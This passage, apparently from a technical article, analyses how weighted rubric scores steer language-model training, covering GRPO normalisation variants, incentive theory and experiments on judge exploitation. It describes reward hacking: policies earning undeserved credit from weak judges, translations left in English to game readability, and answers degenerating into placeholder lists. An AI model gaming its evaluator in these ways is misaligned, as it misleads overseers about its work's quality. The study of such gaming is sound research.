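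A halo acts like an unlisted criterion with a large weight. Suppose the judge adds the same overall impression to all three scores in the example above. The impression then enters the total with a weight of 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1, twice the weight of accuracy. If the impression varies as much as accuracy and is unrelated to the real qualities, picking the highest-scoring of sixteen drafts raises the impression by 0.21 and real accuracy by only 0.11.

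One precaution against halo effects is to give the judge a single criterion at a time. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, use this as their main method for that reason, citing Thorndike and more recent work on related effects in language models. Their main conclusions also held when they ran the same judges on whole rubrics, but they were comparing the judges' accuracy and cost, not measuring halo effects.

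Adding a second judge may not help much. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the automated judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings on all seven of their data sets with graded ratings. If a fluent style misleads one model, it may mislead the others too.

### Stated and actual importance

In league tables, a criterion's influence can differ greatly from its weight. Paruolo and colleagues studied six published indices and measured each indicator's importance as the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if that indicator were held fixed.

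The 2009 Human Development Index ranked countries on four indicators, with weights ranging from one ninth for school and university enrolment to one third each for life expectancy and income. But the indicators had nearly the same importance, between 78 and 84 percent. They are so strongly correlated that each ranks countries in roughly the same way, and the researchers call the weights "little more than cosmetic".

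The 2008 university ranking by the *Times Higher Education Supplement* gave citations and the ratio of teachers to students, its key measure of teaching, a weight of 20 percent each, but citations had an importance of 38 percent and the ratio 21 percent. In the Sustainable Society Index, two groups of indicators had equal weights, but one had an importance of about two thirds and the other less than a tenth, because of negative correlations within the index.

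The share of the gain in the table above is the same as an older measure from psychology, the effective weight. Paruolo and colleagues object that an effective weight can be negative and so can't be a share of the variance. For selecting texts, the minus sign is useful because it shows that selection makes a criterion worse. Concision has an effective weight of −5 percent, so selection makes it worse, but its 0.6 percent share of the variance in the total would suggest only that it is unimportant.

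A designer can also choose the desired influence first and calculate the weights from it. In the three-criterion example, a designer who wants the gains in accuracy, completeness and concision, measured in standard deviations, to have the ratio 5 : 3 : 2 needs weights of about 0.64, 0.17 and 0.19. The best of sixteen drafts then has raw gains of 0.23 in accuracy, 0.70 in completeness and 0.38 in concision. Concision needs a larger weight than completeness, although the designer cares less about it.

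The calculation doesn't always give usable weights. Paruolo and colleagues tried to match each criterion's importance to its stated weight in five of their indices. In four of them, the only solution included negative weights, so no set of positive weights could have given the criteria the importance the developers stated.

These correlations are of limited use to an optimiser. Enrolment is important in the Human Development Index because countries with high enrolment also tend to be rich. A government that raised enrolment and changed nothing else would gain only the stated one ninth of a point for each point of enrolment. Selecting from a fixed pool of drafts can't change the correlations in that pool. But a policy in training, or a writer revising a draft, can learn to change one quality without changing the others, and then the stated exchange rate applies.

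### What GRPO does to a sum of scores

Gunjal and colleagues ran their sixteen-answer experiments with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Papers on GRPO call each criterion's score a reward. GRPO takes a group of answers to the same question and adds up each answer's rewards. From each total it subtracts the group's average total, then divides by the standard deviation of the totals. The result, called the answer's advantage, determines how strongly training encourages the answer or, if negative, discourages it.

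The table shows the calculation for four invented answers, with accuracy marked out of 1 and completeness out of 10. The totals average 5.6, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Total | Total minus average | GRPO advantage | Each score normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 4 | 4.9 | −0.7 | −1.4 | −0.07 |
| B | 0.7 | 5 | 5.7 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.45 |
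| C | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.3 | 6 | 6.3 | +0.7 | +1.4 | +0.07 |

D is the least accurate answer, but GRPO reinforces it most. Dividing by the standard deviation comes too late to change this, because it scales all four numbers by the same factor and keeps their order. Completeness varies about three times as much as accuracy, so it determines the order.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that with a large group and uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. If the rewards are correlated, their covariances also contribute, exactly as in the selection formula. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, describe the standard deviations, on a common scale, as GRPO's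 real weights.

A large spread can also come from noise. Ichihara and colleagues used GRPO to train a small network to choose among fifty options, with three rewards whose noise levels were 10, 1 and 0.1. The network learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. By the same logic, an erratic judge on a rubric takes influence from consistent ones.

### Normalising each score first

The obvious remedy, which MO-GRPO uses, is to subtract each criterion's average from its scores and divide by its standard deviation before adding the criteria together. This puts B in first place, as the last column of the table shows.

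Ichihara and colleagues tested MO-GRPO on translation, with one reward for closeness to a reference translation and one for readability. Under plain GRPO, a Llama model translating into Japanese learned to leave the text in simple English. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its translation score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. With MO-GRPO, both scores rose slightly, readability to 0.69 and translation to 0.66.

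The same thing happened in Chinese, and there the researchers also tried repairing the readability score itself, by adding a heavy penalty for text in the wrong language. GPT-4o-mini compared the results with the untrained model's translations:

| Method | Not in Chinese | Win rate | Not in Chinese, with penalty | Win rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 14.7% | 50.0% | 14.7% | 50.0% |
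| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

With the penalty, plain GRPO comes within 2.5 points of MO-GRPO. Most of the damage therefore required both a readability score that did not account for the language of the text and a sum that let this score dominate.

When two criteria conflict directly, equal influence can mean that nothing improves. In a test on general instructions, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to favour long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. Plain GRPO raised the Llama model's reward-model score from 5.26 to 5.56 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. The researchers regard staying close to the original model as the right outcome, but a developer might question whether the training was worthwhile.

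*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same step to solve a different problem. Suppose a group has two answers, scored on two yes-or-no criteria. If one answer meets neither criterion and the other meets one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the better answer meets both criteria, the advantages are the same, even though its lead is twice as large. GDPO normalises each criterion separately before applying the weights and adding the results. With weights of 1, this gives −1.41 and +1.41 in the second case. GDPO then normalises the totals across the whole training batch.

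Liu and colleagues report that GDPO did better than GRPO in most of their comparisons. When they trained a small Qwen model to call software functions, average accuracy was 32.8 percent with GDPO and 30.2 percent with GRPO, and correct formatting was 80.7 percent and 76.3 percent. A second experiment rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for correct answers to maths problems and for staying under 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). On problems from AIME, a maths competition, GRPO reduced accuracy from 29.8 to 23.1 percent, while GDPO kept it at 29.4 percent. GRPO cut the share of overlong answers from 91.5 to 10.8 percent, and GDPO cut it to 6.5 percent.

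Image captions provide a test closer to ordinary writing. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) rewards captions for correctness, coverage of a reference caption and language quality, and reports that normalising these scores separately works better than plain GRPO. Its 3-billion-parameter model improved on all three main benchmarks. CapRL, an earlier system, gained 12.6 points on a benchmark of how well captions help answer questions about an image, but it lost 16.6 points on one that compares captions by preference, and its average caption length rose from 131 to 403. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation, because the two systems also use different rewards.

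### What separate normalisation gets wrong

Dividing by the standard deviation gives every criterion the same spread, whether or not the differences matter. Olaleye and colleagues note that their own length score lay between 0.61 and about 0.76 for every answer with some accuracy credit. When all the answers in a group have such credit, GDPO stretches this narrow range until the length scores vary as much as the accuracy scores. The training signal may then consist largely of trivial differences in length.

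Normalisation also increases the influence of rare outcomes. If eight of sixteen answers meet a yes-or-no criterion, each of those eight scores +1 on it after normalisation. If only one answer meets it, that answer scores +3.87 and the rest score −0.26. Bai and colleagues found that under GDPO, a single answer often received much of the adjustment for a question. Their alternative compresses large gaps between scores so that one outlier can't dominate the adjustment.

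Normalising each criterion separately also leaves the correlations between criteria unchanged. With standardised scores and the original weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best of sixteen drafts in the earlier example gains 1.59 standard deviations in accuracy and 0.57 in completeness, but only 0.06 in concision. The gain in concision is better than a decline, but far smaller than a weight of 0.2 suggests.

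### CorrGRPO

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) changes the last step of GRPO by replacing the number that divides the sum of the raw rewards. GRPO computes this divisor from the rewards' covariances, so a reward with a large spread dominates it. In the paper's example with three rewards, one supplies 91 percent of the variance. CorrGRPO instead divides by the square root of the sum of the correlations, so every reward that varies counts equally in the divisor.

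Hu and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter coding model trained on seven rewards with their method solved 24.1 percent of 228 held-out programming problems at the first attempt, compared with 15.8 percent with GRPO and 16.2 percent with GDPO. Its average over four coding benchmarks was 51.5 percent, compared with 47.3 percent for GRPO and 48.9 percent for GDPO. On a test of whether software agents finish their tasks and resist malicious instructions, a combined score rose from 60.1 to 89.6 percent for a small model but fell from 80.3 to 79.6 percent for a larger one.

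These gains can't come from a better balance between criteria within a question. As Hu and colleagues show, the new advantages for a question are the GRPO advantages multiplied by one positive number. In the four-answer table, that number is about 1.6, so D, the least accurate answer, goes from +1.4 to +2.2 and still ranks first. CorrGRPO changes how much each question counts relative to the others, and the researchers suggest that it also helps the policy keep exploring longer. When they combined it with GDPO, which does change the balance within a question, the average over the four benchmarks fell slightly, from 48.9 to 48.2 percent.

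### Removing the overlap

Whitening addresses double counting more directly. It replaces the standardised scores with uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one of the original scores, and applies the weights to these components. Bai and colleagues use it for LongCat-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Meituan. The model's training included general writing tasks, scored by a rubric, a model of human preferences and length. They report better instruction following and writing quality.

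Olaleye and colleagues tested whitening on function calls and had mixed results. With three criteria, the weighted score during training was 3.8 percent higher than with GDPO, and whitening scored higher in all seven runs. Accuracy on new questions didn't improve (0.438, against 0.446 for GDPO), and with four criteria it was about 0.03 lower than GDPO's. The method also normalises scores across the batch instead of within each question, so the gain in training may not come from whitening.

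Whitening can also penalise a criterion that the score was meant to reward. It removes what two criteria share by subtracting part of one from the other. If their weights, a and b, differ, the lighter criterion ends up with a negative weight when the correlation between the two exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²).

Olaleye and colleagues saw this in a maths experiment that gave a weight of 1.0 to a correct answer and 0.3 to using the required format. The threshold correlation for these weights is 0.55, but early in training the correlation was about 0.98, partly because the format score counted only when the answer was correct. Correct answers in the wrong format therefore received the highest advantages. Over 500 training steps, the format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. The researchers recommend merging near-duplicate criteria or leaving them unwhitened. Merging is also easier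 to explain to whoever wrote the rubric.

### Changing one weight at a time

The most direct way to measure a weight's influence is to change it, train again and see how the scores on all the criteria change. Liu and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on maths problems. They kept the weight for correct answers at 1 and trained with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for staying under 4,000 tokens. They measured accuracy and the share of answers that went over the limit.

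Before training, the model exceeded the length limit on 85.6 percent of its answers to AIME problems. Training with equal weights reduced this share to 2.1 percent with GRPO and 0.2 percent with GDPO. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share, which moved by less than half a percentage point with GRPO and by at most 1.3 points with GDPO. It rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

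Liu and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since writing a shorter answer is much easier than solving a harder problem. The spread of scores probably contributes too. Once nearly every answer in a group is under the limit, the length scores hardly differ, so their weight has little effect on how the answers compare.

The length weight began to control answer length when the researchers gave credit for length only to correct answers. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 then steadily increased the share of overlong answers with both methods. Even at equal weights, the new rule raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, a larger gain than changing the weights had produced, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2 to 12.3 percent.

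## Why an optimiser neglects some criteria

A criterion's influence depends on its weight, its spread and how hard it is to improve, as with the length limit in Liu and colleagues' experiments. When effort is limited, work on an easily improved criterion can replace work on an important one. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly by looking at employees whose pay depends on only some of their duties.

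### Points per unit of effort

Suppose that someone has thirty minutes to revise a report against a rubric, and the draft still fails four criteria:

| Change | Points | Minutes | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a doubtful figure | 6 | 30 | 0.20 |
| Add headings | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Add a summary | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |
| Define the abbreviations | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |

The last three changes earn 7 points in twenty minutes, so the writer scores highest by leaving the figure unchecked, even though checking it is worth more points than any other single change. The writer skips it because it takes so long. The judge has made no mistake, and the weights may be exactly what the reader would want. With fifty minutes, the writer would make all four changes.

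Most qualities improve by degrees, and each further improvement usually takes more work than the one before. The best way to divide a fixed amount of effort then satisfies this condition:

w1·s1′(e1) = w2·s2′(e2) = ... = μ

Here e1 is the effort spent on the first criterion, and s1′(e1) is how much its score would rise with one more unit of effort. Each product is the number of points the total would gain per extra unit of effort on that criterion. If two products differed, moving some effort from the criterion with the lower product to the one with the higher would raise the total. The common value μ, which economists call the budget multiplier, is how many points one more unit of effort would add. A criterion that would earn less than μ even for its first unit of effort gets no effort.

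Suppose each score grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, so that doubling a score takes four times the effort. Accuracy has a weight of 3 and formatting has a weight of 1, but the same effort raises the formatting score six times as much. The condition makes effort proportional to the square of weight times ease, which is (3 × 1)² = 9 for accuracy and (1 × 6)² = 36 for formatting. Accuracy therefore gets 20 percent of the effort, and its weight would have to double to 6 for it to get half.

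For a human writer, effort is mostly time. For a model answering within a length limit, it can be the number of words. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model, it is the amount of drift. If a criterion's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, raising their average by d requires a drift of d²/(2σ²) on the usual measure, so the same improvement takes less drift on a criterion where the drafts already differ widely. This is why variance appeared in the formula for selection. Best-of-n selection doesn't involve dividing effort, since the drafts already exist.

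Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* that trained policies put effort into what their reward model rewards. The models described below explain what happens to the qualities that earn little or no reward.

### Work that nobody can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected such pay to make teachers work harder. Opponents thought teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

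In their model, an employer pays a wage that rises in a straight line with measured results, and the worker divides effort among several tasks. In the extreme case, an hour of work is equally tiring on every task, so the worker will do some of each only if an extra hour pays the same on all of them. Since an hour on an unmeasurable task pays nothing, any bonus on a measurable one draws all the effort to it.

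Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a contractor renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and a job done without it is worth nothing. They prove that a fixed wage is better than any bonus for punctuality, even though the owner wants the work done on time. The proof also assumes that the contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the owner asks.

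Usually one task displaces only part of the other. If the measurements contain no random error, the best reward for the measurable task is

reward = B1 − k·B2

where B1 and B2 are the values to the employer of one more unit of measurable and unmeasurable work, and k is the amount of unmeasurable work that each extra unit of measurable work displaces. Suppose that B1 is 1 and B2 is 2. If k is 0.25, the best reward is 0.5, half of what the measurable work is worth. If k is 0.5, the best reward is zero. When one kind of work makes the other easier, k is negative, and the best reward is higher than the value of the measurable work alone.

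By the same reasoning, a criterion that competes with a quality missing from the rubric should get less weight than its importance alone would justify. The methods of choosing weights described earlier don't account for this, because they consider how much each listed criterion matters but not what it displaces. There is no exact equivalent of a fixed wage for a language model. The closest is not to train on the score at all and to rely on the care the model already takes.

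### Measures that reward the wrong mix

A score can distort behaviour even without competition for effort. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied contracts that pay workers on a measure that differs from the employer's objective. Such contracts generally don't produce the best behaviour, even when the worker doesn't mind risk. How well they work depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

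*Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) gives a simple model with two tasks. The employer's value is f1·a1 + f2·a2, where a1 and a2 are the worker's effort on each task. The performance measure is g1·a1 + g2·a2, and the worker earns b for each point on it. The worker maximises pay minus half the square of the effort on each task, so effort on one task doesn't make the other harder. The worker therefore chooses a1 = b·g1 and a2 = b·g2. The ratio between the two efforts depends only on the measure, and b changes only their size.

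Suppose that effort on accuracy and effort on presentation are equally valuable to a reader, but the score rises three times as fast with presentation. Then f is (1, 1) and g is (1, 3):

| Reward per point (b) | Effort on accuracy | Effort on presentation | Value | Cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
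| 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| Ideal | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The best reward is 0.4, and doubling it reduces the net benefit to zero. Gibbons writes the best reward as (|f|/|g|)·cos θ, where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the arrows representing the lists f and g, and θ is the angle between them. No reward can make the worker deliver more than cos²θ of the ideal net value, which is 80 percent here. Only a different measure could recover the other 20 percent.

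In training, b corresponds roughly to how strongly the score influences the policy relative to the penalty for drift. So when the score is distorted, some of the damage comes from training too hard, and a developer can reduce that part without changing the rubric.

A measure that correlates well with value can still be a bad target. Gibbons gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and its firm's stock price. The two may be highly correlated because the business cycle moves both, but a manager rewarded only for earnings has a reason to ignore the long-term investments that the stock price reflects. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a measure by two numbers, one for its distortion and one for its risk. A rubric can have the same problem as accounting earnings. Its scores might agree with readers' preferences across many questions simply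 because answers to hard questions tend to be poor, and that kind of agreement doesn't help predict which changes to an answer would please a reader.

### Qualities missing from the score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a score that depends on only some of them. They prove that if optimising the score settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the score is at its lowest possible level there.

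Suppose that, in the final state, an attribute omitted from the score were above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free resources that the optimiser could use to raise an attribute in the score. The score would go up, so the state could not have been final.

The theorem relies on four assumptions:

- All the attributes draw on a common limit, so lowering any of them makes room to raise another.
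- The score always rises when an attribute included in it rises, and it never levels off.
- The optimiser reaches the best possible score.
- Nothing except the omitted attribute's own minimum stops its decline.

The first assumption is often only partly true of text. Under a word limit, a rubric that ignores caveats gives a reason to cut them, because their words could earn points elsewhere. There is no such reason to misspell words when a rubric ignores spelling, since correct spelling takes up no extra words.

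Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, to represent users' limited attention. The score includes only revenue and engagement. The table follows the optimisation from one possible starting point, with a minimum of zero for each attribute:

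| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the score helps at first, because the system starts with little revenue or engagement and plenty of diversity and well-being. After the midpoint, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh the benefit of each further gain in the score.

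An omitted attribute can reach its minimum without much harm if the minimum is tolerable. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem, the harm has no limit when, roughly, moving too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Full optimisation can then leave true value arbitrarily low, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns help to produce this condition, because improvements in the scored attributes become worth less and less as the omitted ones are sacrificed.

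The theorem covers only scores that omit an attribute. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines scores that include every attribute and always rise with each one, but trade them off at the wrong rates. It describes an AI agent that runs a restaurant kitchen on a fixed budget and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. At some trade-off rates, the agent's best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. An agent that optimises such a score always ends at a point where one attribute can improve only if another gets worse. But even if the reader or customer would hate one of those points, some score that includes every attribute leads the agent to it.

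Cross and colleagues prove that harmful scores of this kind exist, but they don't prove that training is likely to produce them. Their result does show that adding a missing criterion to a rubric isn't enough if that criterion's weight is badly wrong.

### Wang and Huang's model

Neither theorem predicts how much effort each criterion gets when the optimiser has some regard for the omitted qualities. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, propose a model that does. An AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, with diminishing returns on each. Every quality has a true weight w, and each quality that the score measures also has a reward weight r. The system behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum with these effective weights:

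- λ·r + (1 − λ)·w for a measured quality
- (1 − λ)·w for an unmeasured quality

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the system would follow the true weights, and at λ = 1 it would optimise only the score. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation.

They prove that when the score leaves out at least one quality, the system puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities and produces less true value than it could. To predict which qualities get the wrong amount of effort, they divide each quality's effective weight by its true weight and call the ratio D. For a measured quality, D is above 1 exactly when the reward weight is above the true weight. They claim that every quality with D above 1 gets more effort than it should.

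That claim is false. Take three criteria with true weights of 1 and scores that grow with the square root of effort. The rubric measures the first two, with reward weights of 1.2 and 5, and λ is 0.5:

| | First criterion | Second criterion | Third criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward weight | 1.2 | 5 | none |
| Effective weight | 1.1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| D | 1.1 | 3 | 0.5 |
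| Share of effort | 12% | 86% | 2% |
| Ideal share | 33% | 33% | 33% |

With square-root returns, the shares of effort are proportional to the squares of the effective weights, 1.21, 9 and 0.25. The first criterion gets about a third of the effort it should, because effort on the second raises the score much more. The claim implies that the first gets too much effort, since its D is above 1. True value is about 18 percent below the ideal. If a reader needed all three qualities at once and value were their product, the shortfall would be 75 percent.

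### The correct threshold

The error comes from treating 1 as the dividing line, although effort depends on how a criterion compares with the others. The marginal condition gives the right line. Let μ* be the budget multiplier under the effective weights and μFB the multiplier under the true weights. (FB stands for "first best", economists' term for the ideal.) If g′ is the rise in a criterion's score from one more unit of effort, the two conditions are

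effective weight · g′(actual effort) = μ*

true weight · g′(ideal effort) = μFB

Because returns diminish, actual effort is above the ideal exactly when g′ is lower at the actual effort than at the ideal. Solving both equations for g′ turns this into

D > μ* / μFB

In the example, with total effort set to 1, μ* is 1.62 and μFB is 0.87, so the threshold is 1.87. The second criterion is above the threshold, and the first is well below it.

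The threshold can also be less than 1. If the reward weights are 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the first criterion has a D of 0.95 but gets 62 percent of the effort, because effort on it now raises the reward most. That is nearly twice its ideal share, even though its reward weight is too low.

Part of Wang and Huang's account still holds after the correction. The total effort is the same in both problems, so any criterion that gets too much effort must take it from another. The threshold therefore lies between the lowest and highest values of D, unless all the values are equal. The unmeasured qualities share the lowest D, so if they get any effort, they get too little. The criterion with the highest D always gets too much. Wang and Huang use their claim to explain why models flatter users, arguing that human raters reward pleasing answers more than they should. That explanation still works if pleasing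 the user has the highest D, but a D above 1 is not enough.

Wang and Huang also claim that a criterion with a higher D gets more effort than one with a lower D. Even if both have the same returns to effort, this is guaranteed only when their true weights are equal. If two criteria have true weights of 1 and 3 and effective weights of 1.5 and 3, the first has the higher D, but with square-root returns the second gets four times as much effort.

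A designer can direct more effort to the first criterion by lowering the second criterion's reward weight. Cutting that weight from 5 to 1.2 raises the first criterion's share of effort from 12 to 45 percent, although its own weight hasn't changed, and reduces the shortfall in true value from 18 to 5 percent. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend the same approach to employers, who can encourage a task by reducing the rewards for the tasks that compete with it. If the second criterion's weight stays at 5, the first needs a reward weight of about 3.3 to get its ideal third of the effort. Checking each reward weight against the true weight would instead suggest cutting the first criterion's weight of 1.2 slightly, which would leave it with even less effort.

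The 18 percent is a loss relative to the ideal, not to the model before training. Wang and Huang assume that a system that ignored the score would already follow the true weights perfectly, so under that assumption an incomplete score can only do harm. Real training also gives a model new abilities, but their analysis omits those gains because it holds total effort fixed.

### When there are too many qualities to measure

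Wang and Huang extend the model to AI agents that use tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, ten tools give 55 qualities and twenty give 210. A long text has a similar problem, because ten factual claims form 45 pairs that might contradict each other. Unless evaluation resources grow as fast as the number of pairs, the share of qualities that the score covers falls towards zero.

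They conclude that gaming grows worse without limit as the number of tools rises. Falling coverage doesn't have that effect in their model, however. In one example, λ is 0.5, every measured quality has a reward weight of 5, all the true weights are 1, and returns follow a square root. The shortfall in true value is then 19 percent when the score covers half the qualities and 30 percent when it covers a seventh, but only 16 percent when it covers a fiftieth. Returns on the few measured qualities diminish as effort goes into them, and the weight the system itself places on true value determines where the rest of the effort goes. If λ were 1, covering a fiftieth of the qualities would lose 86 percent of the value. The weight the system places on unscored qualities therefore matters more as coverage falls.

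### When the neglect weakens

Some qualities improve together. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) calls two tasks substitutes when effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements when it makes that effort easier. For example, looking up a source for a claim makes it easier to notice that the claim is wrong.

Work on a scored quality can also improve an unscored one. In the three-criterion example, suppose that a quarter of the effort spent on the second criterion also counts towards the third. The optimiser now spends nothing on the third criterion itself, but the third still gains as much as it would from 22 percent of the effort, compared with an ideal of 30 percent. The overall shortfall in true value falls from 18 percent to about 5 percent. Wang and Huang also note that unmeasured qualities can benefit from effort on measured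 ones, though some neglect remains unless the two go together perfectly. As with school enrolment in the Human Development Index, a correlation between two qualities in existing drafts doesn't guarantee that work on one will improve the other.

An optimiser also neglects criteria less when it has enough effort for all of them. A yes-or-no criterion earns no more points once the text meets it, so an optimiser with effort to spare moves on to the harder criteria. In the leap-year rubric, brevity and the century rule are compatible, although the two drafts made them seem to conflict. One sentence can satisfy both: "A year lasts about 365 and a quarter days, so an extra day every fourth year keeps the seasons in place, though most century years skip it." It has 27 words and earns all 14 points.

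A ceiling on the score helps omitted qualities too, because it breaks the second assumption of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. Once a text meets every listed criterion, cutting its caveats can't raise the score further, but the ceiling gives no reason to restore them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor uses spare effort well because the owner can ask for careful work and the contractor has no reason to refuse, whereas a model must have learned that care from something other than the score.

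Optimising less is the most general protection. In Wang and Huang's model, a weaker pull from the score corresponds to a lower λ. The table keeps the weights from the three-criterion example and changes only λ:

| λ | First criterion | Second criterion | Third criterion | Shortfall in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 51% | 21% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 86% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 94% | 0.04% | 29% |

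Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which a small increase in the score is certain to increase true value. The optimiser must not waste resources, and the score must include the attributes that currently add the most true value per unit of the shared resource. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement meet the second condition at the start, when they are at 1 and the other two attributes are at 7. They stop meeting it when all four reach 5, where true value peaks. The score keeps rising past that point, from 10 to 14.1, so a developer who watches only the score can't tell when to stop.

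## What language models learn from weighted rubrics

In theory, training on a rubric score improves whatever earns points easily and neglects the rest. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published a detailed test of this in May 2026. They trained language models on rubric scores, then checked two things the training score doesn't measure: whether the answers really met the criteria they got credit for, and whether they were better answers.

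The training data were about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own automatically generated rubric from a collection called RubricHub. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, was trained using GRPO, with sixteen answers to each question.

There were four main runs, one for each combination of subject and judge, with the other training settings kept the same. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run.

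To check the marking, the researchers had a panel of three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) score the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel credited a criterion only when all three models agreed, and its scores were not used in training.

No human marked these answers, but medical and science experts did mark a separate set. On that set, the panel models scored between 79 and 81 for agreement with the experts, on a measure that weights passes and fails equally. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80, and the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76 in medicine and 74.5 in science. By this test, the panel is more reliable than the weak judge but not clearly more reliable than the strong one.

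### The exploitation rate

A rising score can mix real improvement with undeserved credit. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at credit that the policy had just gained. They saved a copy of the model every 25 training steps and had each copy answer the same 300 test questions. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge passes the current copy's answer on it but failed the previous copy's. Then

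exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If all three panel models reject the second, the rate is 3/10, or 30 percent. The measure is conservative, because the rate is zero if even one model accepts that criterion.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend.

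The rate is a share, so it can rise when real improvements run out as well as when false credit grows. The panel's scores suggest that real improvements did run out. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. The self-internalisation gap, a warning sign computed from the policy's own probabilities, peaked at about the same point as the panel's score.

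HealthBench scores, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, followed the same course. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200, then fell to 27.7 percent, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 percent and stayed close to that. Training with the weak judge therefore still improved the model on this benchmark, but stopping earlier would have improved it more.

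Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divergence. This work also comes partly from Scale AI but uses newer Qwen3 models and a different reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 HealthBench questions, GPT-4o-mini's score for an 8-billion-parameter model climbed to 72 percent, while the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the reference judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

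If the reference judge were only stricter by a fixed amount, its scores would be lower throughout but would still rise with the other judge's. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Every science answer also hit the length limit, so some of the fall in science scores may come from answers that were cut off.

### Three kinds of undeserved credit

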